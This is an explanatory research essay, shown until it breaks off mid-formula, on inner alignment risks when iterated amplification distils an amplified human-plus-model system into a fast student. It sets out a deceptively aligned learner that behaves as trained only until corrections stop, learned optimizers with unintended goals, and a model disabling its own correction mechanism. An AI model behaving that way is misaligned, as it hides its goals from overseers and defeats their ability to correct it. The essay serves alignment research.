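# Inner alignment risks in the distillation step of iterated amplification

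## What the distillation step does and why its product might differ

Iterated amplification is a proposed way of training AI systems to do work that no person can do or judge unaided. A typical example is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system, where one person's snap judgment is unreliable and waiting ten years to see how the system performs is far too slow for training. The method alternates two steps. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of an AI model, and combines their answers. In distillation, developers train a fast model to reproduce the answers from this slower process. The person then uses copies of the new model, and the cycle repeats.

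Amplification and distillation could each go wrong, but distillation carries a risk of its own because its training compares the fast model's answers with the slow system's answers, not their aims. A model could match the answers on every training question and still pursue a different aim.

### The loop

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described the method and reported the first experiments on it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) uses Amp(M) to denote the amplified system, a human answering a question with access to a model M. The method trains M to imitate Amp(M), puts the improved M back into Amp(M), and repeats. The amplified system acts as the overseer when it supplies training answers or judges the resulting model.

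M starts out answering at random, so the human gets no useful help from it and answers only the few questions that need none. M learns to copy those answers. The human can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into simpler ones for M to answer. M learns to copy these answers too, and the process repeats with harder questions.

Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, with a short program standing in for the human. One problem is to find where a given item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated k times, for k up to 63. For an even number of shuffles, the program queries M for the item's position after half of them, then queries M again starting from that position. For an odd number, it adds one more shuffle, which it can look up. Lookups alone are enough for two or three shuffles, so M soon learns those. Its answers then let the program work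 out four to seven shuffles, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63. Across the five problems, M learned almost as fast as a model trained directly on the correct answers. The program demonstrated its splitting rule between 6,000 and 24,000 times per problem, whereas direct training took tens of millions of correct examples.

Distillation limits the computation needed to answer a question. Suppose the human splits every question into ten and each helper does the same, for three levels. The bottom level alone takes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 calls, and a fourth level would take 10,000. The distilled model answers the original question in one call. Training never has to build the whole tree either, since each round uses a single level of splitting and a call to M replaces everything below it. Christiano and colleagues write that, if all goes well, the final model approximates "an exponentially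 large team" of copies of the human.

Distillation makes the system faster but less capable. Chi Nguyen, in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), writes that amplification raises a system's ability from X to X + a, distillation lowers it to X + a − d, and a round is worth running only if a is larger than d. The inner alignment worry is that d might include some loss of the right goal as well as of skill.

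### Teacher, student and imitation loss

Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher, is older than iterated amplification and much more widely used. In iterated amplification, the teacher is Amp(M). *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) lists the usual purposes of distillation: moving a large model's abilities into a small one, combining several specialists, and teaching a model to do unaided what it could at first do only with extra context. The distillation step in iterated amplification is closest to the last of these, because the teacher is M plus a human and a set of sub-answers, and the student has to work without the human or the sub-answers.

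The imitation loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce. Write p_θ(A | Q) for the probability that the student, with adjustable weights θ, gives to answer A on question Q, and D for the distribution of training questions. Then

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Q\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{A\sim \mathrm{Amp}(M)(Q)}\big[-\log p_\theta(A\mid Q)\big]$$

In words: draw a question, let the amplified system answer it, charge the student the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that answer, and average over many questions. This quantity is the expected cross-entropy. On any one question it splits into two parts,

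$$\text{cross-entropy}=H(\text{teacher})+\mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student})$$

The first part, the entropy, measures how much the teacher's answers vary and does not depend on the student. The second, the KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are equal. Suppose the amplified system answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%. A student with the same percentages has a loss of 0.61 (using natural logarithms), all of it entropy. A student that answers "yes" 90% of the time has a loss of 0.76, and the extra 0.15 is KL divergence.

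The choice of D matters more here than in ordinary distillation because M becomes the helper in the next round. D must therefore cover the sub-questions the human will ask M, as well as the questions people want answered for their own sake.

Distillation comes in three common forms. In the first, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities over possible answers or next words. In the second, the teacher writes answers and the student trains on them, as Christiano and colleagues did. In the third, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it along the way, so the student gets guidance after its own mistakes, in situations the teacher's answers would never have led to. A human with helpers produces answers, not probabilities, so training on sampled answers is probably the natural fit for amplification, at least at first.

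A student can learn things from its teacher that nobody deliberately put in the training questions. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which gave the technique its name, reports experiments on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained alone made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities. Hinton and colleagues then removed every image of a 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected the student's general tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test. The student had learned this from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits. Hinton and colleagues also remark that a small model typically cannot match the teacher's probabilities exactly.

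### Two alignment problems

The terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019). Outer alignment means that the objective developers train on is the one they want. Inner alignment means that the trained model pursues that objective, rather than another goal that also leads to high scores in training.

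For amplification, the outer question is whether a perfect imitator of the amplified system would be good to have. Hubinger describes the loop's theoretical limit, with unlimited data, model size and training time, as a vast tree of humans consulting humans, which Christiano calls HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"). Whether such a tree would behave well depends on the people in it and the policy they follow. The inner question is whether the weights that training produces amount to a faithful imitator, and it would remain even if the tree were flawless.

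The distilled model might differ from the amplified system it is trained to imitate if it is a learned optimizer, the main subject of the 2019 paper "Risks from Learned Optimization". A learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, is a trained model that itself searches over possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. Whether a model meets this definition depends on what happens inside it, not on how useful its behaviour looks. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it does no searching; the person who designed it did. Most image classifiers don't search either. A network that runs a planning procedure does, and its internal objective is whatever training happened to produce.

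That objective can be wrong without anyone noticing. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach the door in mazes where all the doors are red. Throughout training, the agent earns the same reward whether its objective is to reach the door or to reach something red. In a maze with a blue door and some red furniture, it may navigate competently to the furniture.

A distilled model could likewise learn a different criterion from the one the amplified system uses. Suppose the amplified system judges transit designs by weighing cost against the needs of different groups of riders, and the better design in every training question happens to have more thorough documentation. A distilled model that favours thorough documentation would give the same answers on those questions as one that weighs cost and need, so both would have the same imitation loss.

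In deceptive alignment, the more worrying case, the model behaves as its developers want during training because it expects this to serve a different goal later. The paper's example is a robot on a small grid. The developers want it to go to corner A, but its internal objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over five runs. They correct it only during the first two. If the robot goes to B on the first run, they retrain it to pursue A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then switches, it reaches B three times. A robot with this information does better by its own objective if it goes to A until the corrections stop, and during training nobody could tell it apart from a robot whose objective was to reach A.

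Neither case has to arise in distillation. The student may not be an optimizer at all, and what makes training produce one is a separate, contested question. But the design of iterated amplification allows both cases. The amplified system's objective is not written down but implicit in how the human chooses sub-questions and combines the answers, and Christiano and colleagues hope that the model will learn this goal along with the skill. They also expect that the distilled model will generally not mirror the tree of sub-questions, and may use shortcuts that treat problems as a whole. They count this as an advantage, since working through the pieces separately can be much less efficient. It is a disadvantage for safety, because much of the reason to trust the amplified system is that a person makes each small decision in it and could explain that decision. This reason does not apply to a model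 that only gives the same answers.

A distilled model can also fall short of its teacher through simple incompetence, such as getting sums wrong or misreading questions. These failures are benign. In a malign failure, the model applies its intelligence to an unintended goal. The argument about distillation is mainly about malign failures, since more training should reduce the benign ones.

### The stronger overseer

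Christiano's original argument for safety works like a proof by induction. It starts with an aligned agent, such as a well-meaning person. Amplification should preserve alignment because the person is only coordinating aligned helpers. Distillation should also preserve it, provided the overseer is smart enough relative to the model it trains, which amplification is meant to ensure. In every round, then, a slower, more capable system trains a faster, weaker one and can keep it aligned.

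The toy experiments are consistent with this picture. On the shuffling problem, the distilled model was always less accurate than the amplified system it was learning from, as one would expect of an imitator. But this only compares how well the two answer questions. The experiments did not test the separate skill of noticing that a model has the wrong goal.

Hubinger accepts that an overseer who examines the model each time the training target changes will always be at least as strong as any system the model has learned to imitate. But the model itself may still be stronger than the overseer. Training could find a much more compact way of doing what the amplified system does, and a model that needs less computation for the same work might be able to do more than that system. Hubinger thinks the method needs this compression to compete on training cost, so ruling it out would be a problem.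 Even a stronger overseer might miss a hidden goal, if hiding a goal inside a network is easier than finding one there.

The risk also accumulates over rounds, as Christiano pointed out early on. An induction holds only if every step holds, and each step here holds only with some probability. If each distillation had an independent 1% chance of introducing a bad goal, the chance over twenty rounds would be about 18%. The true chance per round is unknown, and the rounds are unlikely to be independent, since a model with a bad goal would help train its successor.

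Someone who had seen people describe iterated amplification as the first comprehensive proposal for training safe AI asked in a 2020 forum thread, *Does iterated amplification tackle the inner alignment problem?* Hubinger replied that amplification is "primarily a proposal for how to solve outer alignment, not inner alignment", and pointed to separate work on adding checks during training. Another reply was more favorable, on the grounds that the amplified systems people already trust are supposed to catch problems in the next, slightly stronger model. According to a third reply, an early version of the scheme let the overseer look at the model's internal state.

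These replies conflict less than they seem to. The overseer's greater ability protects against a bad goal only where someone uses it. In plain imitation, the overseer uses it to write good answers for the student to copy, which is valuable but doesn't examine why the student gives those answers. Further protection requires either extra checks, such as searching for questions on which the student fails or inspecting its internals, or a reason to think that close imitation rules out a different goal. Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early critic of the scheme, disagreed about how closely the student would imitate the overseer.

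### Distillation in current models

In 2018 people could mostly only argue about this, but developers now routinely distil large language models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of models that the Chinese company DeepSeek finishes training by distillation. DeepSeek first trains separate experts in areas such as mathematics, coding, agent work and following instructions, using worked examples and then reinforcement learning. It then trains a single model on-policy to match them. The loss is the reverse KL divergence, which swaps teacher and student in the formula above. It therefore heavily penalises the student for giving high probability to text that the teacher gives low probability. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) counts more than ten teachers for that model, and finds related methods in MiMo-V2-Flash, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2.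 Outsiders also distil models without the owner's consent, and OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, treats this as a safety problem.

None of these teachers is a human consulting copies of the student. DeepSeek's experts are ordinary networks trained with reinforcement learning, so their students' performance is weak evidence about amplification. But the distillation step is much the same, because training adjusts a student's weights until its outputs match a teacher's. Researchers can therefore measure how closely the outputs match, and what else the student picks up from the teacher, before anyone builds a full amplified system.

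## What a low imitation loss does and does not show

Developers monitor distillation by tracking the imitation loss. A low loss, even on new questions from the same source as the training questions, does not show that the student is a faithful copy of the amplified system. Developers usually can't tell how much of the remaining loss is error, and even a student with very little error may differ from its teacher in ways that matter a great deal.

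### The unknown floor

The imitation loss has two parts, entropy and KL divergence, and only the KL divergence measures error in the copy. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) writes the KL divergence as the student's loss minus the loss the teacher would get on its own answers. When the teacher is a neural network, developers can compute both losses because the network outputs a probability for each answer. The amplified system includes a human and outputs only the answer, so developers can't compute the teacher's loss this way.

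A student with a loss of 0.65 on a yes-or-no question may be copying the amplified system perfectly or doing barely better than a coin flip. If the amplified system answers "yes" 65% of the time and the student matches that probability, the whole loss is the entropy of those answers. The loss is also about 0.65 if the amplified system always answers "yes" and the student gives "yes" a probability of 52%.

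For a question this simple, developers could settle the matter by asking the amplified system a few hundred times and counting how often it gives each answer. That doesn't work for written answers, which rarely repeat. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no method reliable for every possible source can use N samples to guarantee an entropy above ln(2kN²), where a larger k means higher confidence. With a million answers to a single question and k = 100, the limit is about 33 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). The reason resembles the birthday paradox. A million random draws from a list of a hundred trillion answers will almost certainly contain no repeats, so they can't be used to distinguish the list from an unlimited one.

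A 300-word answer with about one nat of entropy per word has a total entropy of about 300 nats. If the student's loss on that question is also 300 nats, the student may be a perfect copy. But a million samples could guarantee only that the KL divergence is at most about 267 nats, which is too weak a bound to be reassuring.

Developers could do better than this by making assumptions about how people write. They can also train a second, stronger student. If its loss is 20 nats lower, at 280, the first student was at least 20 nats away from the teacher. This method can only reveal error, not rule it out. If no student gets below 280, the gap between the best student and the teacher might be zero, or every student might have the same failing.

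### What a small gap leaves open

Suppose the developers somehow knew the KL divergence, and it averaged 0.02 nats per question. Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on the total variation distance, which is the most by which teacher and student can differ in the probability they give to any set of answers:

$$\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}}=\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$$

The same limit holds for the averages because the square root is concave. *Pinsker's inequality for adapted total variation* (2025) proves that the constant in the inequality is the best possible. A simple case comes very close to the limit. If the teacher splits evenly between "yes" and "no" and the student splits 60–40, the total variation distance is 0.1 and the KL divergence is 0.0204.

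So, on an average question, no kind of answer is more than ten percentage points likelier from the student than from the teacher. This limit does not show which kinds of answer have become likelier. Suppose a student behaves exactly like the teacher 98% of the time and otherwise gives an answer the teacher would never give. Its KL divergence is −ln 0.98, or about 0.02, whether the other 2% are typing errors or transit plans rigged to favour one contractor. Training computes the loss only from the teacher's answers, so the content of these extra answers does not affect it. The extra answers may also be concentrated on certain questions.

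Reverse KL divergence would catch this student, but the amplified system can't supply the probabilities it needs.

The ordinary loss penalizes omissions much more heavily. If the teacher gives some answer one time in a thousand and the student never gives it, the total variation distance may be only 0.001, but the KL divergence is infinite. A small total variation distance therefore puts no general limit on the KL divergence, as *On Reverse Pinsker Inequalities* (2015) notes.

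Minimizing imitation loss can push a student in a bad direction when it can't match its teacher. Christiano's early Arbital essay *Against mimicry* gives an example. A human stacks some blocks in about three seconds, succeeding 95% of the time and knocking them over the rest. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the human does. By KL divergence and several other natural measures, the robot imitates the human most closely by failing every time. Suppose the robot has a tiny fixed chance of succeeding in three seconds. The human never succeeds slowly, so giving probability to slow success doesn't reduce the robot's loss, and the loss is lowest when all the remaining probability goes to failing. The human wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, but never demonstrates this. The example is relevant to distillation because students are often smaller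 than their teachers and can't match them exactly.

Developers can also learn little about the inside of the student from how close its outputs are to the teacher's. If two models of a common type, which includes language models, give exactly the same probabilities on all inputs, then under mild conditions their final internal representations are provably the same up to a linear transformation, such as a rotation or a stretch. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that this does not always hold when the probabilities are only close. In these models each input and each label has a vector, and a label gets a high probability if its vector points in roughly the same direction as the input's. Nielsen and colleagues build two models that arrange the labels differently, so that "cat" might sit beside "dog" in one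 and beside "truck" in the other. They then lengthen the label vectors until both models give almost all the probability to the same top label. This shrinks the KL divergence between the models towards zero but leaves the two arrangements as different as before.

Nielsen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in distillation. They trained teachers on pictures of 33 kinds of bird so that both the kind of bird and an attribute, such as the colour of its crest, were easy to read off the final layer. Some students then learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the kind of bird by training on KL divergence. These students named the bird correctly 93% of the time, slightly more than the teachers' 91%. But a linear classifier recovered the attribute from the teachers' final layer 92% of the time and from these students' final layer only 6% of the time, when guessing would give 3%.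 Other students learned to match the raw scores from which the teacher computes its probabilities, and the classifier recovered the attribute from their final layer 72% to 75% of the time.

This result is suggestive but not conclusive. The task didn't require the students to keep the attribute. The students that matched raw scores also reached a lower KL divergence than those trained directly on KL divergence, so part of the difference may be that matching raw scores worked better as a training method. And storing information differently isn't the same as having a different goal. Still, a copy apparently has to be exact, or close by a stricter measure than KL divergence, before near-identical answers imply near-identical workings.

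### The 2018 exchange

Christiano and Yudkowsky had argued about exact and inexact copies some years earlier. In 2018 Yudkowsky wrote a long list of objections to iterated amplification, and Christiano added replies. Many of the objections are about the amplification step, but the ones about imitation start from what Yudkowsky found most attractive in the plan.

Developers can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's cube, but it is much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as switching the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends out mobile phone signals. Yudkowsky calls this the X-and-only-X problem. Developers can train for X because they can test for it, but they want X without any hidden Y. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid the problem because it would have that person's properties and no others. Yudkowsky conceded that this would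 bypass the usual dangers of reinforcement learning, and he was willing to consider some real people, including Christiano, reasonably aligned.

His objection was that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. Beating Shusaku, a great nineteenth-century Go player, is easier than playing so much like him that a scholar couldn't tell the difference. People are far cleverer than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An exact imitator needs all of its subject's abilities on top of its own. Christiano agreed completely, including that nobody could therefore rely on perfect imitation.

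Yudkowsky concluded that a system able to learn such an imitation would itself be dangerous. It would probably be smarter than any human, and the developers would have to trust it before they had the method meant to make powerful AI trustworthy. Using a weaker learner would bring back the problem of inexact copies.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, dispute the idea that a powerful imitator is dangerous in itself. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be imitating humans very poorly, and an advanced imitator will probably imitate them well. They also answer an older argument by Yudkowsky that a good predictor must decide where to direct its attention, and that the part making these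 decisions would want the whole world's resources for the job. They reply that this part would have no reason to think its choices affect anything outside the computation, because they never visibly have.

The main argument works best for copies of individual people. After a few rounds of iterated amplification, the teacher is more like an enormous organisation, so the fact that no single human has ever done something is weaker evidence that the teacher won't do it. The argument also assumes that the imitation is good in the situations that matter, which a low average loss doesn't establish.

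Yudkowsky then asked how fast the safety of exact imitation disappears as the copy becomes less exact, and thought the answer depends on how the difference is measured. He granted that if the copy were exactly like Christiano but five IQ points lower, there would be a pretty good guarantee against hidden extras. But if the only test were that people couldn't tell the copy from a person, he saw no guarantee against anything people can't detect, which includes many lethal possibilities. The imitation loss averages a difference in probabilities, which isn't much like either measure, and nothing in it steers the student's errors towards being a bit slow or ignorant.

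A result about reinforcement learning supports Yudkowsky's worry about distance. Developers often limit how far a model can drift from an earlier model that only predicts text, measured by KL divergence. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed mathematically that this limit isn't reliable for an advanced agent when drift is measured from a learned imitation of a trusted party rather than from the trusted party itself. They also trained a language model with such a limit and found evidence that the problem is plausibly relevant in practice, though current systems were too weak to show it in full. Plain imitation has no reward pulling the student away from its teacher, so the result matters for distillation mainly if the student, or some later stage of training, optimizes for something else.

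Christiano replied that the plan had never depended on perfect imitation. In his view, specific optimization pressures produce misalignment, and imperfect imitation alone does not. An imperfect student can make many mistakes, and may be less useful as a result, but it is acceptable as long as it isn't optimizing for something the overseer would reject. He wanted a scheme in which a large loss of capability doesn't break alignment.

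Christiano accepted that the imitation loss alone does not keep out the wrong kind of optimization. He also wanted informed oversight and reliability. In informed oversight, a smarter overseer sees enough of the student's thinking to tell when an action has an undesirable side effect. For instance, the student might share weights with a model that explains what the student is doing. Reliability means finding the situations in which the student would behave badly, or showing that there are none. Christiano called both hard problems and wrote that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed. He had by then become pessimistic about one route to reliability, training something like a million predictors and comparing them.

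Yudkowsky and Christiano nearly agreed on what a good imitation score proves, but disagreed about whether anyone could build the missing checks in time. Yudkowsky also pointed out that the method needs imitations of systems made of imitations, and that a person's good qualities would have to survive both stages. Christiano called Yudkowsky's objections legitimate difficulties, but thought most of them would also apply to any other approach to alignment.

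According to one commenter, Christiano used a thought experiment to argue that imperfect copies can be tolerated. Suppose humans were doing their best to be helpful, obedient assistants to some aliens. Christiano thought the aliens could train them well enough to get substantial help without a catastrophe. The commenter doubted this at first, since humans would miss countless details of alien life, but later found it feasible because there aren't that many ways to cause an existential catastrophe and most are easy to recognise. If that is right, a student could be quite far from its teacher by any statistical measure and still be safe.

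### Squiggles

Later in 2018, Yudkowsky restated the objection in terms of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce the loss. He said Christiano reasons as if training for X gives you X, when it actually gives you something that mostly fits X, with "weird squiggles". He meant inputs that look ordinary but on which the model departs from what its trainers intended. Image classifiers already have them, since an imperceptible change to a picture can change the classifier's answer. Yudkowsky thought that no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove the squiggles. They might grow into unwanted optimizers inside the model, or they might stay harmless until the system began searching hard for plans, since a plan that achieves something difficult is unusual and so likely to trigger one.

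Christiano replied that he didn't really know what "squiggles" meant. He argued that if a model does badly on new kinds of input, developers can retrain it on those inputs. He guessed that a big enough network with enough data would learn to handle altered pictures, and asked whether Yudkowsky predicted the opposite. He accepted that retraining fails in one important case, when the model's mistake is to dismantle the mechanism that would have corrected it. To prevent this, he argued, the model only has to stay well away from irreversible harm on every input. Many different models would do that, so the model doesn't have to match the teacher exactly.

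Another commenter doubted that developers could separate out catastrophe in this way. The commenter argued that if people use an AI for something as large as preventing nuclear war, avoiding catastrophe is part of all its reasoning, and many small errors in the same direction could add up to a catastrophe. Christiano answered that avoiding catastrophes was meant only to rule out a class of failures, not to guarantee good decisions in general.

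Yudkowsky also said that if Christiano's optimism were justified, generative adversarial networks, which train two networks against each other, would have worked more or less the first time anyone tried them. Christiano replied that they did work the first time, on the night their inventor thought of them.

Christiano thought there was more than a one in three chance that alignment scales well, meaning that once the methods work, they keep working on more capable models without much new effort. He thought Yudkowsky was more than 90% confident that it doesn't. Both estimates are about alignment methods in general, and Christiano didn't give a separate one for distillation. He guessed that about half of their disagreement was over amplification and half was over whether anything like gradient descent can produce a model with a guarantee about its worst behaviour.

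## How closely distilled networks match their teachers in practice

Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that nobody could rely on a perfect copy. Researchers have since measured how closely students usually match their teachers, mostly in ordinary distillation, where the teacher is a neural network that can be given the same test as its student. The match is often surprisingly poor, even when the student could in principle copy its teacher exactly. It is much harder to tell whether the differences matter for safety.

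### Copying a network of the same size

Most earlier work on distillation asked how accurate the student was. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, asked how closely it matched its teacher, which they called fidelity. They measured this in two ways. Top-1 agreement is the share of test inputs on which teacher and student have the same favourite label:

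$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\arg\max_y\, p_T(y\mid x_i)=\arg\max_y\, p_S(y\mid x_i)\Big\}$$

Here p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and the bracket is 1 when the two labels match and 0 otherwise. Predictive KL is the average KL divergence from teacher to student over the same inputs. It compares the probabilities of every label, so it can be large even when the teacher and student always rank the same label highest.

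High agreement between a student and its teacher may only mean that both are good at the task. If one model is right 95% of the time and another 75%, they must agree on at least 70% of inputs, even if neither learned anything from the other. As a control, Stanton and colleagues trained more students on a separate teacher and checked how often those students agreed with the original teacher.

The first experiment tested an easy case. The teacher was LeNet-5, a small network for reading handwritten digits, trained on only 200 images so that it would make plenty of mistakes for a student to copy. It got about 85% of the test images right. A second LeNet-5 then learned from the teacher's answers on 60,000 digits and up to about 700,000 further images of handwriting. With enough images, the two networks gave the same answer on more than 99% of the test images.

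The result was different on a harder task. The teacher was a ResNet-56, a much deeper network, trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The student was also a ResNet-56, so it could have matched the teacher exactly by having the same weights. But the two networks agreed on less than 80% of the test images, even after Stanton and colleagues added 50,000 synthetic images to the student's training data.

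Using more synthetic images raised the student's fidelity to its teacher but lowered its accuracy. With few images, the student was more accurate than its teacher, which is possible only when the two disagree, and it lost this advantage as its fidelity rose. When the teacher was instead an ensemble of three networks, which is more accurate than a single network, fidelity and accuracy rose together, though accuracy rose only slightly. The ensemble is the closer analogy to iterated amplification, where the teacher should be better than the student.

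Even then, the best of many training recipes reached only 86% agreement between a student and its teacher, an ensemble of five. In many cases, students of a different teacher agreed with the ensemble nearly as often as its own students did. Much of the 86% therefore probably came from both models recognising the pictures well, rather than from copying.

### Why the copies fall short

Stanton and colleagues ruled out several explanations for the student's failure to match its teacher. The student had the same architecture as the teacher, so it wasn't too small. They saw similar results with another type of network, with the much larger ImageNet collection of photographs, and with film reviews instead of pictures.

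One experiment tested whether students fail to match their teachers fully because they see too few images, or the wrong ones. The teacher trained on half of CIFAR-100, and students learned from its answers on the same half, the other half, or both. Students that learned from images the teacher hadn't trained on matched it slightly better, but the best agreement was only about 85%.

The main problem was optimization. The students didn't match their teachers even on the images used for distillation. With 50,000 synthetic images added, agreement on the training images was 95%. Agreement fell to about 60% when the student learned from images that combined random rotations, flips and colour changes. Varied images help a student match its teacher on test images, but they also make optimization harder.

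Longer training helped a little. A smaller student network, ResNet-20, agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data and on 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a blend of the teacher's final weights and random ones. Training still ended at a poor match when the teacher's weights made up a quarter or less of the blend, but agreement rose to nearly 100% when they made up three-eighths. A near-perfect match was therefore possible, but training from a random start didn't find it. Starting the student from the teacher's initial random weights made no difference, with test agreement at 77% and predictive KL at 0.84 either way.

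Developers of an amplified system couldn't use the remedy of starting the student near the teacher's weights, because their teacher is a human with helpers, which has no such weights. They could start the student from the current model M, but M is only one part of the teacher.

Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021) were more optimistic in *Knowledge distillation*, arguing that distillation works well if the teacher is "patient and consistent". Teacher and student should see each image cropped and altered in exactly the same way, and training should last far longer than usual. On four small and medium-sized photograph datasets, a ResNet-50 student eventually matched the accuracy of a teacher that needs about ten times as much computation. Some of these runs lasted a million passes through the data. On ImageNet, the student reached 82.3% accuracy, compared with the teacher's 83.0%.

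These figures are accuracies, though, and two models with those accuracies might agree on as few as 65% of the images. Stanton and colleagues tried several of the same measures, including giving the teacher and student identical images and training for longer, and still found a large gap between their predictions. Beyer and colleagues also found that computing the teacher's answers once and reusing them saves computation but works badly. On a small set of flower photographs, this gave a much lower training loss but a worse student. The problem might be worse for amplification, since a human can't answer thousands of slightly altered versions of every question.

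Disagreement on a fifth of the test images has little direct bearing on inner alignment. An image classifier that answers "otter" where its teacher answers "seal" probably doesn't have a goal at all, let alone a different one. To find evidence of a different goal, someone would have to check whether the disagreements form a pattern in which the student competently works towards something the teacher doesn't want. No one checked for this in these experiments.

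Ordinary training often fails to produce an exact copy of the teacher, even under very favourable conditions. This weakens the argument that a distilled model is safe because it exactly copies something trustworthy. Small mismatches also add up when the model becomes the helper in the next round. Suppose the distilled model gives the amplified system's answer on 95% of sub-questions and the human asks it ten. If the mismatches are independent, all ten answers match only about 60% of the time. The human may notice some of the bad answers, and many will be harmless, but the next teacher will still differ somewhat from the system the developers intended.

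### Does fidelity matter for performance?

Developers mostly choose training methods by how well the student performs, but the evidence is mixed on whether better-performing students also match their teachers more closely.

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, varied how much data the student gets. With a tenth of CIFAR-100, a student trained on the correct labels was 35% accurate, and one trained on the teacher's probabilities was 61% accurate. With all the data, the advantage shrank to about two percentage points. Across data sizes and datasets, this advantage correlated strongly with fidelity, measured as the student's agreement with the teacher beyond that of a student trained on correct labels. They therefore revised the earlier conclusion, arguing that most of the benefit of distillation goes along with closer agreement, but that perfect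 agreement is unnecessary and never occurred in their experiments.

The student also gained less when it was trained only on the teacher's most likely label rather than on the teacher's probabilities, especially with little data. This is a disadvantage for amplification, where the student has only answers to learn from.

The link between fidelity and performance looks weaker for language models. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) distilled Qwen and Llama models and tested them on 19 sets of tasks. The students had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the teachers had up to 14 billion. Distillation improved the smallest students by about 10 percentage points on average in mathematics, but hardly improved the 7-billion-parameter ones.

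On simple arithmetic problems, small students gave the same final answer as the largest Qwen teacher up to 94% of the time. But such problems have one right answer, so two competent models will usually agree whether or not one has copied the other. Across the students, Ramesh and colleagues found no statistically significant positive link between agreement with the teacher and performance. The rank correlations on six sets of mathematics problems ran from −0.09 to −0.63, and only two were clearly distinguishable from zero. On eight sets of common-sense questions, they ran from −0.32 to 0.21.

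The results of Ramesh and colleagues don't flatly contradict those of Lanzillotta and colleagues, who compared students of one architecture trained on different amounts of data. Ramesh and colleagues pooled students that differed in size and had different teachers. A large student may score well and agree less with its teacher simply because it relies more on what it learned before distillation.

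Ramesh and colleagues also compared the written reasoning of teacher and student using BLEU, which scores how many short runs of words two texts share. Students whose reasoning looked more like the teacher's were not noticeably more accurate. This suggests that in amplification, a student's accurate answers are little evidence that it works the same way as its teacher. However, BLEU is a crude measure, because two students can do the same calculation in different words or use the same words around a different calculation. A second measure, based on similarity of meaning, gave almost the same ranking, but it also compares only the text.

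A student may also copy its teacher's usual answers without copying how unsure the teacher is. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) distilled GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, into the still smaller DistilGPT2 on biomedical questions. Students trained on one sampled answer per question gave a narrower range of answers than the teacher. In amplification, if the amplified system answers "yes" to a question only 70% of the time, the helper in the next round could give a confident "yes".

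With enough questions, one sampled answer to each should suffice, because an exact copy of the teacher still has the lowest imitation loss. The narrowing presumably comes from limited data: the student is trained on one answer to a question and never learns that others were possible. Using three answers per question helped only a little. The teacher's noise then accounted for 11% of the variation in the student's "noise", up from 7%, and for 13% when Cui and Pei also weighted the answers by how variable each model was.

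In another of their experiments, all students started with the same weights and learned from the same answers, and the students' range of answers was about as wide as the teacher's, or very slightly wider. So the narrowing depends on the set-up. The models are also tiny by current standards, so the work is worth repeating on larger ones.

### Strong teachers and small students

Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, found that larger models often don't make better teachers. They attributed this to small students lacking the capacity to mimic large teachers, a problem researchers now call the capacity gap. Distilling in several steps, through models of intermediate size, didn't solve this, but stopping the teacher's training early helped.

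Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the gap in language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. In every case, the KL divergence between teacher and student grew as the teacher became more capable. They fitted a formula for how well the student predicts ordinary text, which in simplified form is

$$L_S=L_T+g\left(\frac{c_1}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{c_2}{K^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

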